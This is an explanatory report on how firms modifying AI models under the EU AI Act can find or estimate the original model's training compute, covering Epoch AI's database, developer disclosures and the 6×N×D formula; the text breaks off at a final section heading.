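# Public records of AI training compute and how far firms can rely on them

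## Training compute and why a firm needs another company's figure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train an AI model. Developers and regulators count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and for the largest models the count runs to 27 digits. Since 2023, lawmakers have used this number to decide which legal duties apply to which AI models. The European Union's AI Act relies on it at several points. Enforcement of the Act's rules for makers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) began on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

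A company that trains a model from scratch can calculate the training compute from its own records. If it starts from another company's model, it often lacks some of the information it needs, because part of the training took place in that company's data centre.

### What training a model involves

A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. Training sets the values of those parameters. A language model is trained on text cut into tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The training software runs a stretch of tokens through the model, which predicts what comes next. The software then measures the error in the prediction, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

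Processing each token during training takes arithmetic, and a model with more parameters needs more of it per token. Training compute is therefore roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on little.

Developers usually train models in stages. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns general abilities from a large and broad set of data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal contracts or good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

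The stages after pre-training used to take little compute by comparison. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Their share has begun to grow. A study for the European Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, cites an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on these later stages. Sources differ on whether to count them in the total.

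What other firms can do with a finished model depends on how its maker releases it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train them further on their own machines. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and customers can use it only through the maker's service, which sometimes offers paid fine-tuning.

### A total, not a speed

A floating-point number is a computer's way of storing a fraction or decimal, and one FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s or FLOPS, which chip makers use for operations per second, a measure of speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

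Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second for the relevant kind of arithmetic. At that speed, it completes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. One chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers use thousands at once.

Adding one to the exponent multiplies the figure by ten, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23. Databases often write 3.8 × 10^25 as 3.8e25. The models below illustrate the range. Two of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of such figures. The smallest comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which describe the model without naming it.

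| Model | Training compute | Reported or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 600 million parameters | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | Estimated (European Commission) |
| Inflection-2, from the developer Inflection | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Reported by the developer |
| Llama 3.1-405B, from Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Estimated (Epoch AI) |
| Grok 4, from xAI | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Estimated (Epoch AI) |

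The last model used nearly four thousand times as much compute as the first. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and estimated that compute for leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already have surpassed Grok 4. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations for Astra, which is second-hand and safest to treat as an estimate.

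### Why lawmakers chose this number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first legal threshold of this kind in October 2023, requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, which set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Training compute appeals to regulators largely because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A developer about to spend millions on a training run has already planned the size of the model and the amount of data, which together determine the total. This helps a regulator who wants safeguards in place before a model reaches the public, since testing what a model can do requires a finished model and counting its users requires a released one.

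Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on what they call an optimistic assumption about rental prices. A high threshold therefore does not cover universities and small companies, so they need no separate exemption. They add that the measure is hard to manipulate. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. The company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much compute was used without seeing the model or its data.

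Training compute matters because it is connected to what models can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's prediction error, or loss. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage when they are misused or fail.

The Commission's guidelines use training compute as a proxy for a model's generality and capabilities because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". The Commission acknowledges that the proxy is imperfect.

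### The imperfect proxy

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is linked to risk only through a chain of loose correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". A model's danger also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, and a count of operations measures neither.

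The links weaken further over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. That amounts to four doublings in three years, so a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP three years earlier. A fixed compute threshold then covers ever more capable models, but can miss new models that are as capable as those it first covered. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, though they use little compute themselves. Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from long computation when they answer a question.

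Recent disclosures are further evidence that ranking the leading models of 2026 by training compute alone would not reliably put them in the right order. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) drew attention to a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. A reply to the post specifies that this covers most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, so the very largest may be exceptions. The models it covers used well below the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which was released in 2025.

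Alternatives to compute have their own defects. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called this much better than compute alone because much of today's progress comes from efficiency. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity leaves out everything after pre-training and that scores vary with how a developer splits text into tokens. Perplexity also can't be measured until a model has been trained, so it lacks compute's advantage of being available earlier.

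In answer to the objection, Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what precautions each of those models needs. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which identifies very large platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users and then requires them to assess their risks. Erben and colleagues accept the same role for compute, and recommend raising the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

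The AI Act allows exceptions to its compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

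This seems sound as a defence of thresholds for developers, because a crude first filter does limited harm if a better test follows. But it assumes that the number is cheap and easy to obtain, which is true for the company that ran the training. Verification through chip suppliers helps a regulator, but not a third company that has only built on the finished model.

### The firm with half the numbers

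Suppose a software firm sells a document-review tool to insurers in the EU. It has neither the money nor the need to pre-train a model, so it starts with an existing one, called the original model. It may download an open-weight model or pay for access to a closed one. It then trains the model further on insurance documents and sells the result. Such a firm is called a downstream modifier.

The firm must now find out whether it is still a customer of the original developer or has become a provider of a general-purpose AI model. A provider has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, though a firm that modifies a model has these duties only for the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether the firm counts as a provider depends on whether it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The guidelines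 are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A firm can calculate the compute it used from its own records. For example, running 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days at 40% of their top speed takes about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of 1% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B, which is far below the threshold. But it is about half of the compute used to train the 600-million-parameter model in the table, which is over the threshold. Few firms would train so small a model further on half as much text as its maker used, and the Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present. Still, a firm cannot tell from its invoices and logs alone whether it has crossed it.

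The original developer holds the other figure. The firm can count the parameters of a downloaded model, but the file does not show how many tokens the developer trained it on. If the model is closed, the firm may know neither number. If the firm fine-tunes the model through the developer's service, it may not even know how much compute its own fine-tuning used, because the work runs on the developer's chips. According to the guidelines, control over the parameters may also affect who counts as the modifier.

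The Act also does not guarantee that the model's maker will pass the compute figure on. The Commission's FAQ lists computational resources in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities. Its list for companies that build on the model covers intended tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but does not mention compute.

The legal lines that can matter to the firm are these:

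- **10^23 FLOP**, together with the ability to generate language, images or video: the Commission's indicative line for a general-purpose AI model.
- **10^25 FLOP**: the point above which the Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties.
- **One third of the original model's training compute**: the Commission's indicative line for modifiers, with a fixed fallback threshold for a firm that can neither know nor estimate the original's figure.
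- **A combined total**: the measure in laws that add the original model's compute to the modifier's own.

Under the guidelines, a firm that doesn't have the training compute figure for the original model should try to estimate it before using the fallback. If the developer has published nothing, the obvious place to start is a compute database such as Epoch AI's, which may already have an estimate.

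## Who publishes training-compute figures and which models they cover

Epoch AI calls its database the largest of its kind. It listed over 3,500 machine-learning models in July 2026, the earliest from 1950, and 3,731 by late November. Of those, 1,429 (38%) had a training-compute figure, so a firm may find its original model listed without one. Well-known open-weight models usually have a figure, but the newest closed models usually don't.

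Several other publishers show compute figures, but the best known take them from Epoch AI. The other original sources are the developers and a few researchers who make their own estimates.

### What gets into the database

Epoch AI's entry rules are loose. A model needs reliable documentation, it has to learn from data, and somebody must actually have trained it, so a design on paper doesn't qualify. Staff then mark some models as notable. Under Epoch AI's current rules, any one of these is enough:

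- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art results, usually on a recognised test
- historical significance
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher

Staff can also add the label at their own discretion. In November 2026, 1,128 models had it.

Epoch AI runs an automated Google search for new releases every week, and its staff add others by hand. It aims to list major models within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018, and probably worse in specialised areas such as audio generation.

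When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI gives preference to the version that used the most compute, though it may add smaller versions if they are notable in their own right. Firms that want to fine-tune a model often prefer a smaller version because it is cheaper to train and run, but smaller versions are more likely to be missing from Epoch's data.

A firm that modifies a smaller version of a model can't safely use the larger version's compute figure. Epoch AI's figures for Meta's Llama 3 family range from 7.2 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of about 53. A firm that modified the smallest of these models but used the largest one's figure would set the one-third threshold at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^23.

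### What an entry contains

Each model has one row, with columns including its developer, release date, size, chips and training time. Some of these columns help a reader estimate a missing compute figure, but they also have gaps. The table shows how many of the 3,731 models had an entry in each column in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI.

| Column | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
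| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Method used to find training compute | 1,449 | 39% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Base model, if the model is a fine-tuned one | 709 | 19% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Fine-tuning compute, if any | 260 | 7% |
| Utilisation (share of the chips' peak speed achieved) | 63 | 2% |

The notes are the most useful part for a firm that has to justify a number, because they contain the evidence and arithmetic behind an entry, written as free text. Epoch AI gives the notes on Meta's Llama 2-70B as an example. Meta reported using 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 for this model. Multiplying that by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 40% gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The notes also contain a second estimate, based on the model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens,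 of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two results are within 9% of each other, and a reader can check every step. About 45% of models have such notes, though the notes don't always cover compute.

Most rows also have a confidence label. Epoch AI bases it on the most uncertain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, ignoring any that are blank. Because 3,535 models have a label but only 1,429 have a compute figure, a "Confident" label often does not apply to compute at all.

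Anyone can download the whole database as a spreadsheet, which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes as updated daily. The licence is Creative Commons Attribution, so a firm may use and republish the figures if it credits the source. Readers can report mistakes or missing models by emailing Epoch AI's data team. The figures can change when new evidence appears, so a firm that relies on a figure should save a dated copy of its row, including the notes.

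The downloaded file may contain columns that the main documentation doesn't describe. A copy that the dataset-hosting site DataHub made in March 2026 has columns for a lower and an upper bound on training compute. Where Epoch AI has filled them in, the bounds are more useful to a cautious firm than a single number.

### Definitions that have changed

Epoch AI defines a frontier model on its main database page as one that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. In late November 2026, its guide to the columns still gave the older definition, the top 5. A model that ranked seventh at its release meets only the newer definition. Epoch AI's changelog entry for May 2025 records only that staff "clarified" the criterion.

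The definition of "notable" has also changed. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* required more than 1,000 citations, while the current rules require 5,000. The main page still gave the lower number in July 2026. Since July 2025, the documentation has covered every recorded model, rather than only the notable ones. Counts of "models in Epoch AI's database" from different years may therefore use different criteria for which models to include.

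Epoch AI's labels don't change a firm's legal position, because the EU's thresholds depend on FLOP. They do affect which models a firm will find, since some publishers copy only the notable ones. The "large-scale" label has a fixed threshold of more than 10^23 FLOP, the same number the Commission uses as its indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model. In November 2026 the database marked 521 models as possibly at or above that number. Some of them may turn out to be below it, and the mark takes no account of what a model can do, so the 521 are not a list of general-purpose models.

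### Copies of the same estimate

A firm that searches the web for a model's training compute may well find the same figure on several reputable sites, usually because several publishers have copied it from Epoch AI.

Our World in Data, a website that presents research data to general readers, publishes an interactive chart called *Notable AI models*. It takes the figures from Epoch AI and separates those the developer reported from those Epoch AI estimated. A figure counts as reported if "Reported" is among the methods Epoch AI lists for it, even if there are others. Every other figure counts as estimated, including the few for which Epoch AI has not yet recorded a method.

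The retrieval date on such copies is a better guide to how recent the numbers are than the date of the last update. In early December 2026, the chart page listed its last update as 12 March 2025, although Our World in Data had retrieved the data on 26 November 2026. An older chart, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), already showed the same March date in September 2025.

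Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a widely cited annual survey of AI. The research and development chapter of its *AI Index Report 2026* uses a snapshot of Epoch AI's data from 12 February 2026, so it lacks later additions and corrections. The report's editors warn that Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand and that the result is not a census.

DataHub's copy is a month newer, from 19 March 2026. Its page lists about 21,600 rows, but the database had some 3,500 models three months later. The site probably counts lines of text in the file, and long notes run over several lines. A firm that read the row count as a count of models would think the database covered about six times as many models as it does.

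Academic papers can also repeat compute figures from other sources. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress. He took his compute values from Epoch AI, Our World in Data and, where appropriate, developers' release reports. His audit is good evidence of which models have public compute figures, but it can't confirm that the figures are right.

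Agreement between these sources shows only that nobody made a copying error. The two calculations for Llama 2-70B come closer to a real check because they use different evidence. Although both numbers come from Meta, chip-hours and token counts are measured separately, so a mistake in one would not carry over to the other.

### Developers' own documents

Developers are the first-hand source for training-compute figures. Many publish a model card, a short document on how they made a model and what it is for, and some add a longer technical report. A few state the total training compute, as Inflection did for Inflection-2. Others publish the figures needed to calculate it, as Meta did for Llama 2. Epoch AI takes its figures from these documents where it can, so a firm should read the original before relying on Epoch's database.

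Developers often don't publish a training-compute figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The team had changed many of its questions since the previous edition, which may explain part of the drop, but the questions on compute stayed largely the same.

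Developers can also stop disclosing training compute. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for the 2024 edition and none for 2025, although its overall score of 66 was well above average. Wan and colleagues report that companies had to submit their own transparency reports for the 2024 edition, and that several revealed FLOP totals for the first time. It is therefore worth asking a developer directly, although a small customer has less leverage than the publisher of a ranking.

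Companies that publish a model's parameters may still not disclose how they trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release open-weight models but averaged only 30 points for transparency. Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The largest developers are disclosing less. Stanford HAI notes in the AI Index that American developers have not directly reported training compute for recent models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders need those figures to estimate compute well, so the estimates in the database get worse as developers disclose less.

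### Which models have a figure

Costa's audit has the clearest numbers on the difference between open and closed models. He sampled 62 AI systems and closed the record on 12 August 2026.

| | Systems in the sample | With a compute figure | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 19 |

The 19 include every closed model in the sample that came out in 2026. This is the audit's most discouraging result for firms that build on recent closed models.

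Costa lists four systems that he knows are missing from the sample. He chose systems partly because they had the records he needed to analyse compute and capability. That could well have favoured open-weight models that already had a compute figure, in which case 35 out of 35 overstates the coverage of open-weight models. The selection is less likely to explain the missing figures for closed models, since choosing systems this way should have left fewer figures missing.

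He also argues that the gaps are not random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. A firm should therefore not assume that a model with no compute figure is small, since some of the largest recent closed models have none.

A much broader study of open models gives a less encouraging result than Costa's 35 out of 35. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates the carbon emissions from training the popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The study began with 6,638 repositories (a repository is the page and files for one model) that had at least 5,000 downloads by August 2025. Removing duplicates left 5,227 models, and training them emitted an estimated total of about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, give or take 24,000.

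The team needed a FLOP figure for each model that lacked better data, and usually had to calculate it. For language models, they used the number of parameters and training tokens. Their data and code are public, so a firm whose open model is missing from Epoch AI's database can also check there. Because the team did its own calculations, these estimates are more independent than copied figures, but they still depend largely on what developers disclosed, and some of the inputs are averages from similar models.

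Wang and colleagues sorted the repositories into three tiers by how much the developer had disclosed. The counts below include duplicates that the team later removed. The last column gives the results of tests in which the team estimated emissions while treating known information as missing.

| Tier | What the developer disclosed | Repositories | Typical error in estimated emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
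| 1 | Enough to cross-check, such as chip type, chip-hours or FLOP | 742 | Used to calibrate the other tiers |
| 2 | Part of it, such as FLOP only | 2,623 | 90% within a factor of about 1.2 |
| 3 | Parameters only, or nothing usable | 3,273 | 90% within a factor of about 2 |

About half of the repositories, and 70% of those for language models, fall in the lowest tier. Many of these hold small or fine-tuned models that no regulator is likely to ask about, so the problem is smaller for a firm using a major release. The figures still show that a model can be open, popular and almost undocumented. The type of graphics chip used is given for only 18% of the 5,227 models, the number of chips for 8% and the training time for 3%.

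The table gives errors for emissions estimates, which a firm can't apply to FLOP figures. The team converted FLOP to emissions by multiplying by the energy each operation takes, the data centre's overheads and the carbon intensity of the local electricity. An error in the FLOP figure can offset an error in one of these other factors or add to it. The team estimated 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, while the developer disclosed 1,900, and that gap alone doesn't show which factor was wrong.

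They also compared their estimates with the emissions developers had disclosed for 292 models. With the most extreme errors excluded, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figures. This is a tougher test than predicting data they had withheld, and the estimates did noticeably worse on it.

Developers' own figures can also be unreliable. Of 338 models with disclosed emissions, Wang and colleagues excluded 46 because the numbers were inconsistent or implausible. One was a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model with reported emissions of 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the estimate for OpenAI's much larger GPT-3, though the Nvidia model used only about a hundredth of the training compute. The emissions figure no longer appears on the model's page. A developer's statement is the best starting point, but it is still worth checking against the model's size.

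### Looking up particular models

Besides the main database, Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The version from about mid-2025 has 33 models, and the entries for some of the better-known ones are shown below.

| Model | Developer | Figure (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and dataset size |
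| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | An earlier model, the training cluster and test scores |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | Comments on cost; range 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with related models; probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | None | Judged to be above 10^25 |
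| o3 | OpenAI | None | Judged to be above 10^25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | None | Judged to be above 10^25 |

The figures are based on very different evidence, though they look equally precise in a column. Nvidia published the size of Nemotron-4 and of its dataset, so the estimate can be calculated by multiplication. For GPT-4o, Epoch AI inferred the figure from the model's scores on standard tests. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is an educated guess, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

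Eight of the 33 models have no training-compute figure. Epoch AI still lists them because of their performance and the computing power their developers had. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are "reasoning" models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering. This raises their test scores, so the scores are a poor guide to their training compute.

A model's entry on this list can be useful even if its compute figure is blank. If a model used more than 10^25 FLOP, a third of its compute is more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The software firm that ran 64 H100 chips for a month used about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or a fiftieth of that. It therefore doesn't need the exact figure for the original model, as long as Epoch AI is right that the model used more than 10^25 FLOP. This reasoning doesn't work for another 22 models that Epoch AI thinks are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out.

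Going by Costa's audit, a firm should expect the database to have blanks for closed models released in 2026. Some estimates appear only in articles, so it is worth searching those too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, for example, compares only the final training run of each model and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. A firm that takes a number from such an article needs to note what the number includes.

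A firm can estimate the training compute of an open-weight model that is missing from the database if the developer has published the number of training tokens. The estimate combines that number with the model's parameter count.

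## Counting operations from a model's size and training data

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D estimates a language model's training compute, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission's guidelines cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, for this rule. Most mistakes come from using the wrong value for N or D.

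### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the work in training a language model is matrix multiplication. The software represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer of the model multiplies that list by a table of parameters. To do this, the software multiplies each parameter by one number from the list and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for every token. A table of 1,000 by 4,000 has 4 million parameters, so it takes 8 million FLOP per token. Some papers count a multiplication and its addition as a single operation, which halves their totals.

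This is the forward pass, which produces the prediction. The backward pass, which traces the error back, takes twice as many operations because each layer needs two results. The first is how the error depends on each of the layer's parameters, which the software uses to adjust them. The second is how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the software uses to continue back to the previous layer. Each result takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the algebra. The total is two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, or 24 million FLOP per token for the example table.

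The backward pass doesn't always take exactly twice as many operations as the forward pass. In experiments on small networks, Epoch AI found backward-to-forward ratios from 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer's ratio is 1:1 because it has no earlier layer to pass anything back to. Adjusting the parameters with Adam, a common method, takes about 18 more operations per parameter, but the software does this only once per batch of tokens. For a batch of a million tokens, the rule already counts six million operations per parameter, so another 18 are negligible. The ratio is close to 2:1 for deep networks trained in large batches, including today's large language models.

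### Dense models

The rule works best for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A dense model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That matches Epoch AI's figure for the smallest Llama 3 model. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in missing figures, staff prefer to count operations when they have the information. Counting operations avoids the guess about utilisation that estimates from chips and training time usually require.

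The European Commission used the same formula for most of the examples in the annex to its guidelines. Three of those examples are below, with the products recalculated.

| Example in the annex | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Model C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Model G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

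Model A has six times as many parameters as Model C, but Model C's developer used eleven times as many training tokens. Model C is therefore above the line of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model, while Model A is below it.

D has to be the number of tokens processed, not the size of the dataset. Model G's developer, for example, had only 61 billion tokens of data but trained the model on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Using the dataset size for D would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164.

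N can be ambiguous too, even in a dense model. Some developers count both the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and the table that turns the model's results back into tokens, while others, including Kaplan and colleagues, leave both out. The first table involves almost no arithmetic, because the software only looks up a row, but the second is used in an ordinary matrix multiplication.

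Whether to count a model's two embedding tables hardly matters for large models, but it can for small ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists 379 billion parameters for the largest one and 376 billion without the tables. One of the small models has 5.06 billion with them and 3.78 billion without, a gap of 34%. The best count for estimating compute is between the two figures, because only one of the tables involves much computation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also warns that ignoring these tables can bias compute estimates for small models.

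### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. They contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are its active parameters. The others are not used for that token, so N in the formula should be the number of active parameters.

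Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how much difference this makes. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that each mixture-of-experts layer has 384 experts, of which 8 process any one token, plus one expert that processes every token. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, and Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

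| Parameters used as N | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 × (32.6 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | 6 × (1.04 × 10^12) × (15.5 × 10^12) | 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first result is right, but the second is 32 times too high. It puts Kimi K2 well above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, when the model used less than a third of the threshold amount.

For a firm that modifies Kimi K2, the error runs in the other direction and is more dangerous. The firm's limit is a third of the original model's training compute, which is 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the correct figure but 3.2 × 10^25 by the wrong one. A firm relying on the wrong figure would believe it could use ten times as much compute as Moonshot used for pre-training and still be under the limit.

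A reader who takes the formula in the Commission's annex out of context could make this mistake, because the annex defines P, its symbol for model size, as the total number of parameters. The Commission offers the formula only for "some dense" language models. For all other models it gives a more general method, which is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For Kimi K2, that method leads to the active parameter count, because idle experts perform no operations. Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI both explicitly say to use active parameters.

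The figure for Kimi K2 is still somewhat uncertain. Near the end of pre-training, Moonshot trained the model on 400 billion tokens and then on 60 billion in longer passages. The *Kimi K2* report does not make clear whether these are included in the 15.5 trillion. If they are not, the total rises by 3%, to 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers sometimes announce a model's total number of parameters first and the active number later. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it disclosed a total of 2.8 trillion. The news article *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, but the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion. Any compute figure based on the early estimate would have been about half what it should have been. The card doesn't give the number of training tokens, so a firm can't complete the calculation from the card alone.

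### Vague token counts

A developer may publish a model's exact size but say only that the model was trained on "trillions" of tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters would take 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP on 2 trillion tokens, just below the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP on 15 trillion, far above it. A firm should therefore calculate a range, and if that range crosses a legal threshold, the firm needs better evidence.

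Rounding the token count matters much less. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on approximately 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and rounding to the nearest trillion changes the result by only about 3%. A firm would make a larger error by overlooking that Moonshot started from Kimi K2, whose training had already used 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The 15 trillion tokens account for about 2.9 × 10^24 more. The rule gives the compute for one stage of training, so a firm has to apply it to each stage and add the results.

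### Long contexts

The rule leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each token to others in the same passage. Attention compares tokens with each other, and because these comparisons use no parameters of their own, an estimate based on parameter count doesn't include them. Doubling the length of the passage, or context, doubles the number of comparisons for each token.

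How To Scale Your Model gives a formula for the extra computation in a typical model. The formula is the context length divided by eight times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token. The table applies the formula to two common widths.

| Context length in training | Extra compute, width 4,096 | Extra compute, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 13% | 6% |
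| 8,192 tokens | 25% | 13% |
| 32,768 tokens | 100% | 50% |
| 131,072 tokens | 400% | 200% |

These percentages are somewhat high because the formula includes comparisons with later tokens, which most language models ignore and efficient software can skip. Some newer designs also avoid most comparisons between tokens. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of comparing every pair of tokens.

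The relevant length is the one the developer used in training, which is often much shorter than the one it advertises. Kimi K2 can handle 128,000 tokens at once, but Moonshot pre-trained it almost entirely on passages of 4,096 tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and used very long ones for only about 5% of the training. For that model, Erben and colleagues compare the simple rule's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, which is about 7% higher. They recommend the simple rule in most cases and a detailed count if most of the training used passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

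The Commission tries to exclude the problem cases by limiting its formula to "large" models, but its test doesn't work. Under a footnote in the July 2025 guidelines, a model is large if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the context length. For a context of a million tokens, that is about 83,000 parameters, and every general-purpose model has far more. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the Commission cites, compare one twelfth of the context length with the model's width. Firms should use this original test, which a model with a width of 8,192 clearly fails at a million tokens.

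### Images, video and frozen parameters

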